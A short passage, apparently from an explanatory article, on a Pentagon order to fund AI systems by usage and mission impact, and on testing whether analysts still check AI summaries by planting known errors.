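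Hegseth ordered the CDAO to collect usage figures for each AI system and to base future funding mainly on those figures and on measures of mission impact. Heavy use could mean that a model works well or that its users no longer check it. The Pentagon could find out which by occasionally giving analysts a summary with a known mistake and recording how many notice it.
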